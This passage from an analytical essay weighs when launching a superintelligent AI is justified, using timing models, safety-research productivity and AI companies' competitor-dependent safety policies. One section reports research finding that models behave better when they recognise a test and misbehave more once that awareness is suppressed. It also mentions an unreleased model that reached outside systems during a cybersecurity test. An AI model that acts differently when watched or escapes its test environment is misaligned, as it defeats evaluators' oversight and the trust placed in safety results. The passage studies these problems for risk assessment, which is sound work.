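People who agree about whose deaths to count can still disagree about when to launch if they have different expectations about how much danger the AI would remove or how quickly safety research would reduce the launch risk. The formulas for accepted risk are based on two assumptions that have little evidence behind them: that a successful launch ends nearly all the background hazard, and that the launch risk falls at a known rate $k$ while people wait.

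### When a new danger justifies more launch risk

In Bostrom's basic timing model, the accepted risk is $q^* = (\lambda-\mu)/(\lambda+k)$. The earlier examples of rising danger increased the background hazard $\lambda$ and left the residual hazard $\mu$ alone, so they took for granted that the AI would remove the whole of the new danger. Suppose instead that a new danger adds $d$ to the background hazard and that a successful launch would remove only a share $\phi$ of it. The rest remains after the launch and adds $(1-\phi)d$ to the residual hazard. The accepted risk becomes

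$$q^*_{\text{new}} = \frac{\lambda+d-\mu-(1-\phi)d}{\lambda+d+k} = \frac{\lambda-\mu+\phi d}{\lambda+k+d},$$

and it changes by

$$q^*_{\text{new}}-q^* = \frac{d\,(\phi-q^*)}{\lambda+k+d}.$$

A new danger therefore raises the accepted risk only if the AI would remove a share of that danger larger than the risk people already accept. This rule follows from Bostrom's formula but is not in his paper. With his figures, the accepted risk starts at about 19 percent. A new danger that adds five percentage points to the yearly hazard raises it to about 41 percent if the AI would remove all of the danger, but lowers it to about 13 percent if the AI would remove none.

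A danger that continues after the launch weakens the case for launching sooner, because doing so does not help anyone escape it. The danger also shortens the long life that a successful launch would bring, so people have less to gain by risking the years they already have.

The table gives the accepted risk for the same five-point danger at three rates of safety progress.

| Share of the new danger the AI would remove | Launch risk falls 1% a year | Launch risk falls 10% a year | Launch risk falls 50% a year |
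|---|---|---|---|
| No new danger | 69% | 19% | 3.4% |
| None | 29% | 13% | 3.2% |
| A quarter | 43% | 20% | 4.8% |
| Half | 58% | 27% | 6.4% |
| All | 87% | 41% | 9.7% |

If the AI would remove half of the new danger, people who expect research to cut the launch risk by 10 percent a year should accept more launch risk than they would have without that danger, while people who expect a cut of 1 percent a year should accept less. The second group was already willing to launch at a 69 percent risk, and removing only half of the danger isn't enough benefit to justify a risk that high.

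People who count only extinction usually accept a launch risk of around 1 percent or less, so for them almost any removable share passes the test. But the share still determines how far the accepted risk rises. Suppose the goal is to maximise the expected length of humanity's future, the extinction hazard is 0.1 percent a year, $k$ is 0.1, and a new weapon adds one percentage point to that hazard. The accepted risk rises from 1 percent to 9.9 percent if the AI would remove the whole threat, and to 5.4 percent if it would remove half.

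The share of the danger that launching removes can also be negative, because an AI that faithfully served its users might help some of them build the weapon. If the launch made Bostrom's five-point danger a fifth worse, the accepted risk would drop from 19 to 8 percent.

How long the AI takes to remove the danger matters much less. If the five-point danger continued for ten years after the launch and then ended, the accepted risk would fall only slightly, from 41.2 percent to 40.9, because each year of delay in launching would still postpone the end of the danger by a year. The ten years would matter more to someone who discounts the future, or if they were spent on work that people could do before the launch, such as building vaccine factories.

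Bostrom's starting figure of 19 percent depends on his assumption that the AI would remove about 97 percent of mortality. If it only halved mortality, the accepted risk would be about 10 percent before any new danger arose.

### Faster progress and total risk

Economists have studied a broader version of this problem, which is whether speeding up technology as a whole makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely. In the simplest model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, all the danger is state risk, and the hazard rate $\delta$ depends only on the level of technology, $A$. If technology keeps advancing, the world passes through each level once, and the cumulative hazard is

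$$\int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA,$$

where $\dot A$ is the speed of progress. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level and therefore halves the hazard accumulated there. For example, a stage of technology with a hazard of 1 percent a year carries an 18 percent chance of catastrophe if it lasts 20 years and 9.5 percent if it lasts ten.

Faster progress can raise the risk over the next few years and still lower the total risk, because people would have to pass through the dangerous stage anyway. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returned the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

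In their numerical example, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and rises for roughly another 25 years before it falls, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. Compared with never launching, an AI that only brought about this jump would justify a launch risk of about 1.1 percent, while one that ended all the danger immediately would justify up to 35 percent. The case for a risky launch therefore depends much more on ending the dangerous period than on getting through it a little faster.

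The result also requires everything that affects the danger to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves on its own schedule, perhaps because laws and institutions take time to develop. The hazard at time $t$ is

$$\delta_t = \frac{A_t}{(1+t)^2},$$

so technology raises the danger while safety measures reduce it at a fixed pace. If $A_t$ grows as the square root of $1+t$, the cumulative hazard is 2 and humanity has a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If $A_t$ grows in proportion to $1+t$ or faster, the cumulative hazard has no limit and catastrophe is certain.

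An early launch would be closer to the counterexample if superintelligence sped up weapons research while treaties and inspections took as long as before, and closer to the simpler model if it sped up defences just as much. A developer who cites this research in favor of launching sooner needs some reason to expect that defences would speed up as much as weapons research.

### Risk that comes from progress itself

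State risk leaves out the danger of taking a new step, which is the main worry about launching a superintelligence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add it by letting the hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power $\zeta$. Covering a given amount of technological ground then carries a total hazard proportional to

$$\dot A^{\,\zeta-1}.$$

If $\zeta$ is 1, speed makes no difference, because each experiment carries the same risk whenever it takes place. If $\zeta$ is 0.5, doubling the speed cuts the total risk by 29 percent. If $\zeta$ is 1.5, doubling the speed raises the total risk by 41 percent. This might happen if several companies released new models at once and overwhelmed the people who test them.

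The answer also depends on how governments respond. In the model, an ideal planner reacts to faster and riskier progress by giving up more consumption for safety. Once such precautions are under way, a brief acceleration can reduce the total risk even if $\zeta$ is above 1, partly because one safety measure in the model can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens does protect against risks from many laboratories, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that the assumption fails for equipment that every laboratory needs separately. It probably also fails for AI if researchers have to examine each new AI system individually.

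In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, quotes a passage from the paper explaining why the safest rate may also have a limit. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth adds transition risk, and the safest rate balances this against the state risk of lingering. That rate is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

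The quoted passage doesn't support 2PM's conclusion that slowing technological progress usually makes civilisation more likely to fail. It shows that a permanent standstill is not the safest choice, but launching in ten years instead of two is not a standstill, and the safest rate of growth could be positive and still slower than today's.

### Whether the danger will subside

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed depends on the hazard eventually falling towards zero. They give an economic reason to expect this. As people grow richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose, so they give up a growing share of their potential consumption for safety. The hazard first rises and then falls, a pattern called an existential risk Kuznets curve after a similar theory about pollution.

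Long-run survival is possible in their model only if doubling people's consumption more than halves the value of an extra unit of consumption. If that value falls more slowly, catastrophe is eventually certain, and moving faster can bring it sooner. For example, a world that stopped where the risk of catastrophe was 0.01 percent a year could expect to last 10,000 years, while one that rushed ahead and stayed at 0.1 percent could expect to last only 1,000.

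The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger will subside. In *High risk, low reward*, he points out that people who fear a catastrophe this century usually blame powerful new technologies. Future technologies will be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the danger will grow. He also doubts that greater wisdom or cooperation would reduce it enough. China and India each contain more than 15 percent of the world's population, so a government that represented everyone would have less than seven times as many people to protect as the Chinese or Indian government does. That difference alone would make preventing extinction less than seven times as important to it.

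Thorstad objects to the Kuznets curve on several grounds. An early version of the theory, by Aschenbrenner alone, treated consumption as the source of the danger, but the threats that worry people most come from advances in AI and biology. Spending more on safety may also fail or backfire. For example, technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could be used to send one towards it. Finally, every country benefits from a safer world whether or not it pays, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others.

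Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model survives Thorstad's criticism. It answers the objection about consumption, since advanced technology now raises the hazard directly. But it still assumes that a society could make itself safer by keeping its consumption constant and spending all further growth on safety, and the asteroid example challenges that assumption. The objection about countries leaving others to pay for safety also remains, and they accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

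Thorstad's doubts can support either launching or waiting. People have less reason to wait for the danger to pass if it will stay high without superintelligence, but less reason to launch if it will stay high even after a successful launch. A 20 percent risk of extinction each century is about 0.22 percent a year. With $k = 0.1$, the accepted risk is 2.2 percent if the AI would end the danger, but 1.2 percent if a risk of 10 percent a century would remain after the launch.

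Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage such risks. His argument therefore doesn't rule out that a large share of the risk is removable. But besides curing diseases, such an AI would have to stop people everywhere from building dangerous weapons, and many people would consider that much power dangerous in itself. An AI that only gave its users good medicine and good advice might prevent most ordinary deaths but leave much of the risk of war.

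Better forecasts could narrow the disagreement about the removable share. Forecasters in tournaments could estimate the chance of each catastrophe in the decades after a successful launch and in the same decades without one, and the difference would give $\phi$ for each danger. Researchers could also get some evidence from existing AI by measuring whether each new model shortens defenders' time to repair a software flaw more than attackers' time to exploit one, or whether it speeds up the delivery of vaccines as well as their design. To estimate $\zeta$, they could compare the number of serious incidents per new model in periods of fast and slow releases.

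### How productive safety research has to be

Waiting makes a launch safer only if people learn something useful in the meantime. In his paper on risk ceilings, Gan asks what a regulator could promise without knowing how productive safety research is. The regulator wants to cap the monthly hazard from AI and guarantee that no stage of development arrives more than 12 months late, because a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up. Gan's scenario caps the hazard at about 1.6 percent a month for each company, rather than the AI Futures Project's 1 percent, which gives a total hazard of 0.049 a month for three companies.

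Pausing development stops the step hazard, but the models already in use keep generating state hazard, so a pause alone is not enough to meet such a cap. Without safety research, the final model in Gan's scenario would generate a state hazard about 57 times the cap. Researchers would need to halve it almost six times, which would take about 17 months even at Gan's fastest rate of one halving every 2.9 months.

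The permitted delay extends development from 18 months at full speed to 30 months. If research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months would be too short, and no rule could satisfy both promises.

In Gan's solution, the lab uses all its computing power for safety research for 12 months, then follows its original development path exactly a year late. Because computing power quadruples in a year, the same capability research takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the lab can use the rest for safety.

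| Productivity of research, relative to Gan's assumption | Can the regulator keep both promises? | Chance of catastrophe | Value of services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | no | | |
| 57% to 69% | unknown | | |
| 69% | yes, using all spare computing power for safety | 8% | 13% |
| 100% | yes, with a cheaper version of the plan | 8% | 4.1% |

The more cautious plan in the third row cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 8 percent, but customers get no service until development ends after 30 months. If research were as productive as Gan assumes, the same plan would cut the chance to 2 percent.

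The cap alone guarantees very little safety. Companies whose hazard stayed exactly at the cap for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk is much lower in Gan's plan because the hazard stays well below the cap for most of that time.

All these figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan notes that other estimates of the danger are below 75 percent. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent.

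Gan estimates the productivity of safety research by working backwards from the AI Futures Project's judgement that enforced risk limits would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Treating those limits as a 12-month pause, Gan calculates that a month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, which corresponds to a $k$ of about 1.03 a year. If launch risk fell at that rate, Bostrom's formula would give an accepted risk of 2.3 percent.

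A modestly different judgement would change the conclusion. If the risk limits cut the chance of catastrophe only to 60 percent, Gan's equation would give 3.6 percent a month instead of 8.3. The accepted risk in Bostrom's formula would rise to about 5 percent, and research would be too slow for the regulator to keep both promises at the same cap under any rule.

If research achieved nothing, slowing down could increase the risk of catastrophe. Gan finds that, in that case, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab would spend longer operating dangerous models. Making labs do their research with models from 21 months earlier would raise it by 16.8 points.

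A year-long pause at the beginning would still lower the chance by 4.7 points. The early models are fairly safe, and the lab's growing computing power would let it pass through the later, more dangerous stages faster. This assumes that the danger of each step doesn't depend on how quickly the lab takes it ($\zeta = 1$ in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms). If $\zeta$ were higher, the rush after the pause could add more danger than the pause had removed.

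### What tests of current models show

Researchers can observe how often AI models misbehave, and by that measure safety improved in 2026. Anthropic found that its Sonnet 5 model did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, including how well it resists misuse and avoids taking risky actions on its own initiative. The company also described Claude Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released by a significant margin, as quoted in *Section 4a*, a summary of its report on the model.

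According to the same report, Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model Anthropic had released. It misbehaved less often than earlier models, but it was more capable, so it could do more damage when it misbehaved. Launch risk therefore doesn't necessarily fall when misbehavior becomes rarer. Companies also improve their models' safety and capabilities at the same time, whereas $k$ measures how much safer one particular AI would become if its developers waited.

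Estimates of overall risk have sometimes risen while behavior improved. In its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents from cybersecurity tests. The earlier rating may have been too confident, so the increase does not necessarily mean the models had become more dangerous.

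Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned this significantly more often than earlier models did. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites research that found signs of such recognition in a model's internal activity in about 26 percent of problems from a standard programming benchmark and 16 percent of tests for destructive coding, but in under 1 percent of real conversations.

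A model that recognises a test may still behave normally, so these percentages don't prove that the results are wrong. Experiments that suppress the recognition are better evidence. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that misbehaviour reliably increased when OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research removed models' awareness of being tested. Some of the measured improvement had therefore come from models behaving better because they recognised a test. The paper also raises the opposite possibility, that models sometimes misbehave in tests because they are doing what researchers seem to expect.

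*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

Tests can greatly overstate how much safer a new model is. Suppose a model misbehaves in about 2.2 percent of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test, which it does in 10 percent of test runs. Testers then see misbehavior in about 2 percent of runs. A year later, its successor misbehaves in 2 percent of real tasks and recognizes half the tests, so testers see misbehavior in 1 percent of runs. Measured misbehavior has halved, although actual misbehavior has fallen by only about a tenth.

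Suppose a developer knows that the launch risk is 50 percent today and uses the test results to estimate how quickly it falls. Under Bostrom's basic model, the developer would launch after 3.9 years, believing that the risk was down to 3.4 percent. If the risk had really fallen by a tenth each year, the risk at launch would still be 33 percent. The developer should have waited 9.4 years and launched at 19 percent.

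Making tests more realistic would help, but only up to a point. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the AI Security Institute measures whether models recognize tests, by counting how often they mention unprompted that they are being tested and by asking them to tell records of tests from records of real use. The institute warns that some suspicion may be unavoidable. Many of the most serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to AI, so a model has good reason to suspect that such a task is a test.

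Evaluators with access inside AI companies could collect better evidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that they look for problems during training, test the finished model before release and monitor how people use it afterward. Comparing the pre-release test results with the monitoring data would show how far tests underestimate misbehavior in practice. The paper also proposes testing whether today's safety methods are likely to work on more capable models, since some methods already fail outside the conditions in which researchers developed them.

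The value of waiting depends heavily on whether methods carry over to stronger models. In Gan's scenario, if half of what researchers learned became obsolete as models improved, his plan to learn first would no longer fulfill both promises, even if research were as productive as he assumes.

To measure $k$ itself, researchers would have to separate safety progress from changes in capability. They could keep a copy of one model, apply each year's best safety methods to it, and record how its misbehavior changed in tests it rarely recognized as tests. They could also plant hidden flaws in models and measure what share another team could find and repair, and how quickly that share rose.

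Even these measurements would concern small failures, because nobody can repeat a catastrophe to count how often it happens. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a failure has less than a 1 percent chance takes about 300 independent trials with no failures. Researchers can run that many trials for a minor flaw, but they have to infer the risk of the launch itself from failures that people survived.

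## Whether the argument licenses haste

When a company has to decide whether to release an AI, no one can yet measure its launch risk or the danger outside. Anthropic and OpenAI have written rules for this decision that let them adjust their safeguards in response to other developers. The rules cover current models rather than superintelligence, but they rely on the same idea, that a more dangerous world can justify a lower safety standard.

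### How Anthropic's exception grew

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for catastrophic risks. The company sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and required stricter safeguards at each level. It promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became too capable for the safeguards it had ready. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

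Anthropic allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency". An example would be a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, developing AI so recklessly that it would probably soon cause a global catastrophe unless stopped. If AI would help to stop it, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially. It would do so only in consultation with governments and would publish its reasons as far as possible. This is close to Binder's and Bostrom's reasoning, because the danger is grave and using the AI would reduce it.

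By version 2.2, in May 2025, the exception was much wider. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection and seriously endangered the world. The exception no longer required that the other developer be malicious, that the catastrophe be imminent, or that Anthropic's AI help prevent it. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

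Anthropic had also changed its justification for lowering its safeguards, which was now that its own models would add only a little to an existing risk. In the timing models, people accept the risk of a launch because a successful one removes a danger. Under version 2.2, the danger from the rival would remain and Anthropic would add to it.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The new version, 3.0, contains no general promise to pause when safeguards fall behind. It lists the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

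Anthropic blames a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit if all companies were careful, but a company that is careful alone may achieve nothing. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could become less safe. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

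In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) also gave more practical reasons. Its tests had produced ambiguous results, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. A single company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards the old policy would have required. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable governments was not yet possible.

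These reasons show that the old promises had become impractical, not that the outside danger had grown. That may be a good reason to change the promises, but it is a different argument from Binder's or Bostrom's. The ambiguous tests also show a limit on learning by waiting. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models could help people make biological weapons, but by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were already available. If a company doesn't wait for a slow experiment to finish, the results come too late to use.

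### What version 3.4 requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix of three commitments that depend on competitors. Two apply to "highly capable" models, which cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. The table summarises the commitments, and its last row adds a situation for which the appendix makes no commitment.

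| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no rival soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed those measures, and delay as needed until it does |
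| A rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A rival with weak safeguards is close behind | None |

The appendix offers the least in the situation Anthropic is most worried about. Its first commitment also ends once Anthropic believes it has lost its lead. A reckless rival could therefore end Anthropic's restraint by catching up, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

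The policy does not force Anthropic to race. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, and in version 3.4 it added that it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. But Anthropic is also free to continue, so its rivals cannot count on its restraint when they decide whether to slow down themselves.

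The policy also regulates arguments from marginal risk, the risk a deployment adds relative to a stated baseline. If Anthropic concludes that AI poses a high risk across the industry but still wants to go ahead, partly because its own models add little to it, the company must compare its models and safeguards with its rivals' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that helps oversee the company, must both approve.

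These rules make it harder to use the argument quietly, and Anthropic has not always needed it. In the misalignment chapter of its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company based its case on the models themselves, arguing, for example, that they were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

The commitments about highly capable models may already apply. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on November 10 Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the research threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it wasn't certain. Both judgements can be right, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

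### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI included a similar rule in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from AI. The rule lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the framework singled out this rule.

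OpenAI's conditions are stricter than those in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which did not require Anthropic to remain more careful than the rival. But the requirement to be more protective achieves little by itself. If the rival blocked half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could drop from blocking 99 percent to 51 percent and still satisfy it. The assessment of overall risk might prevent this, depending on the baseline. Total risk has risen a great deal since before the rival's release, but OpenAI's own adjustment may seem to add almost nothing if the baseline is set just after that release.

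The trigger could also be easy to meet. Open-weight models follow closed models within months and have no enforceable safeguards. If OpenAI judged them to be high-risk, an exception meant for unusual circumstances could apply almost all the time.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, it was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test, and OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards.

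### Whether caution by one company backfires

Anthropic is right that total risk depends on what every developer does, but it is less clear that one company's pause would make the world more dangerous. In Gan's scenario with three labs, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to 57 percent even when only one lab slowed down. The strongest reply is that the scenario leaves out the outcome Anthropic fears, in which a careful company loses its influence and leaves careless ones in charge. That reply holds only if the company is more careful than its rivals and would lose much of its influence by slowing down.

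GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, gives version 3 a mixed verdict in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. GovAI thinks it's better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It also welcomes the new public reports on risk, although these still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything comparable. Whether the new policy does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how others respond.

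One piece of evidence came on November 30, when Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had postponed the public release of its latest model and limited employees' use of it. The company wanted better protection against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model, such as hacking. Amodei said the delay could last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January.

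The rules on competitors therefore haven't stopped Anthropic from holding back a model on its own. But six weeks is a short delay, so it is little evidence of what the company would do if safety required two years. Short delays are also easy to justify. Suppose this were the launch of a superintelligence in Binder's model, with a launch risk of 20 percent and a background hazard of 2 percent a year. Waiting six weeks would lower the chance of success by just under 0.2 percentage points, so the delay would be worthwhile if the new safeguards lowered the launch risk by more than that.

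### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and a terrorist could use either one to plan an attack. Together, the models create a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. Each company can truthfully report that its model adds no risk, because the terrorist would otherwise use the other one. Anthropic defines a marginal argument as one that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The two companies could avoid this risk by acting together, even if neither can avoid it alone.

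The argument is weaker for accidents. Suppose two companies each have an AI with an independent 5 percent chance of escaping control and killing everyone. The first company creates a 5 percent risk, and the second raises the total to 9.75 percent. That increase of 4.75 percentage points is almost as large as the 5 points the second company would add if its rival did not exist. A reckless rival is therefore a better excuse for weak protection against misuse than for weak protection against losing control of an AI.

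Judging each release against the models already available can also let the total risk climb. *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (Jide Alaga and Michael Chen, 2025) and *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) both raise this problem. Suppose companies take turns releasing models, and a rule lets each release add up to half a percentage point to the yearly chance of catastrophe. If every release adds the full amount, the chance reaches 5 percent a year after ten releases, although no company has broken the rule. A ceiling of 1 percent, measured from a world without advanced AI, would have stopped them after the second release.

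The solution is to keep the baseline fixed. *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended that companies limit the absolute risk they add above a chosen baseline. Its example was a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would have been impossible without AI. A limit like this still leaves out dangers that people would face anyway, but a rival cannot loosen it by releasing a dangerous model.

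Anthropic saw the problem in 2023, when it excluded other companies' language models from the baseline in a footnote to its first policy, explicitly to avoid a race to the bottom. It did allow that a model that had needed strict safeguards could later need fewer if defences such as vaccines or cybersecurity improved enough. That is a sound reason to relax safeguards, because better defences reduce the harm a model can do, whereas a rival's dangerous model does not.

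Anthropic still uses a fixed baseline to help determine whether a model is dangerous. Version 2.2 used the online resources of 2023 as the baseline for measuring how much a model would help amateur weapon-makers. In version 3.4, the threshold for developing new biological and chemical weapons likewise refers to a world with only the best AI of 2023. But when Anthropic decides whether to go ahead with a dangerous model, it may now take its rivals' models into account.

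A baseline can move even if rivals do nothing to move it. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's highest threshold for AI research was two years' worth of progress in one year, measured against the average pace from 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that effective computing power, which combines more computing with better methods, grew 35-fold in an average year, so the threshold was about a 1,000-fold increase in a year. Version 3.4 requires progress at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. If human researchers alone had reached 100-fold growth a year, the threshold would rise to 10,000-fold.

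Anthropic wants this threshold to detect AI that is speeding up its own development, not the effect of hiring more staff or buying more chips. That is reasonable, but society has just as little time to prepare for more powerful AI when the speed comes from people. Anthropic records revisions to this baseline in a public changelog, so outsiders can at least see when it changes.

### What a wrong estimate costs

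Even a company with a fixed baseline can misjudge the danger outside. Suppose again that the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls at a rate of $k = 0.1$ in Binder's model. The best plan is to launch after 30 years if the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, and after eight years if it is 1 percent. The table gives the overall chance of success for each plan and for a compromise plan for someone who thinks the two hazards are equally likely.

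| Plan | Launch risk accepted | Success if the hazard is 0.1% | Success if the hazard is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch after 8 years | 9.1% | 90.2% | **84.0%** |
| Launch after 14 years | 4.9% | 93.7% | 82.6% |
| Launch after 30 years | 1.0% | **96.1%** | 73.3% |

Someone who believes the hazard is 1 percent when it is really 0.1 percent launches 22 years too early and loses about 6 percentage points. Someone who makes the opposite mistake loses about 11 points, so waiting is not automatically the safe choice. Of the two extreme plans, launching after eight years is better if the chance of the higher hazard is above about 36 percent.

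The compromise is much safer than either extreme. It loses 2.3 points if the hazard turns out to be low and 1.4 points if it is high. Someone unsure about the danger therefore has little reason to act as though either the highest or the lowest estimate were certain.

These losses also shrink at the lower hazards that most extinction forecasters expect. If the choice is between 0.01 and 0.1 percent a year, believing the higher figure when the lower is true loses 0.7 points, and the opposite mistake loses 1.3. Frightening forecasts can do the most damage when the estimates are high, which is also when the pressure to launch is greatest.

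People can cut short a wait that turns out to be too long, but they can't undo a launch that came too early. Suppose they plan to wait 30 years because they think the hazard is 0.1 percent a year, but learn in year 15 that it is 1 percent. If they launch immediately, they still have an 82.2 percent chance of success, less than 2 percentage points below the best possible. This favors waiting, but only if people are likely to notice their mistake. They would need better evidence than survival, because even with a 1 percent hazard, they would have an 86 percent chance of going 15 years without a catastrophe.

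A developer that wants to launch has a motive to make two errors at once, overestimating the outside danger and underestimating the risk of its own AI. Suppose the background hazard is really 0.1 percent and the launch risk is 20 percent, but the developer believes they are 1 percent and 10 percent. It launches after one year, when the real launch risk is still 18 percent. The chance of success is 82 percent, compared with 96 percent for the best plan. Together, the two errors lower the chance of success by 14 points, more than twice as much as the first alone.

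Outsiders can find such errors only if they can see the evidence. In its August report, Anthropic estimated that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR's evaluators, who read the unredacted version, thought the public text understated the acceleration. According to Zinner, they calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. They considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

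The disagreement was small, and Anthropic gave METR the evidence. But the result was so close to the threshold that a reader of the public report could not have checked the conclusion. The later judgement that Anthropic had met the threshold relies on largely private forecasts about future models. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. That concern is legitimate, but it also means that competition makes the estimates harder to check.

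### Haste after the danger has gone

The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, began with an argument about a dangerous rival. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany might be pursuing one. The fear was reasonable, because scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous winter and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists.

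Germany was not close to building a bomb, however. In 1942 the German army concluded that one would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the work continued only on a small scale. The Allies didn't learn how little Germany had achieved until November 1944, when Alsos, an Allied intelligence mission, found the papers of German nuclear scientists in Strasbourg.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working at the Los Alamos laboratory, left the project at the end of that year because the Germans had given up theirs. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience. The others kept working through Germany's surrender in May 1945 and tested a bomb ten weeks later. In August, the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

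In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled asking his colleagues why they stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others worried about their careers. Ending the war was a serious reason, and it may have been good enough. But people had justified the project by the fear of a German bomb, so continuing it for a different reason called for a new decision.

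After such a change, people who had been right to hurry should slow down and demand far stronger evidence of safety. In the earlier extension of Binder's model, the accepted risk falls from 25 to 1 percent when a rival who would launch at a 50 percent risk disappears. In practice, the project had employed more than 100,000 people and built whole towns, and few of those involved had any reason to reopen the question.

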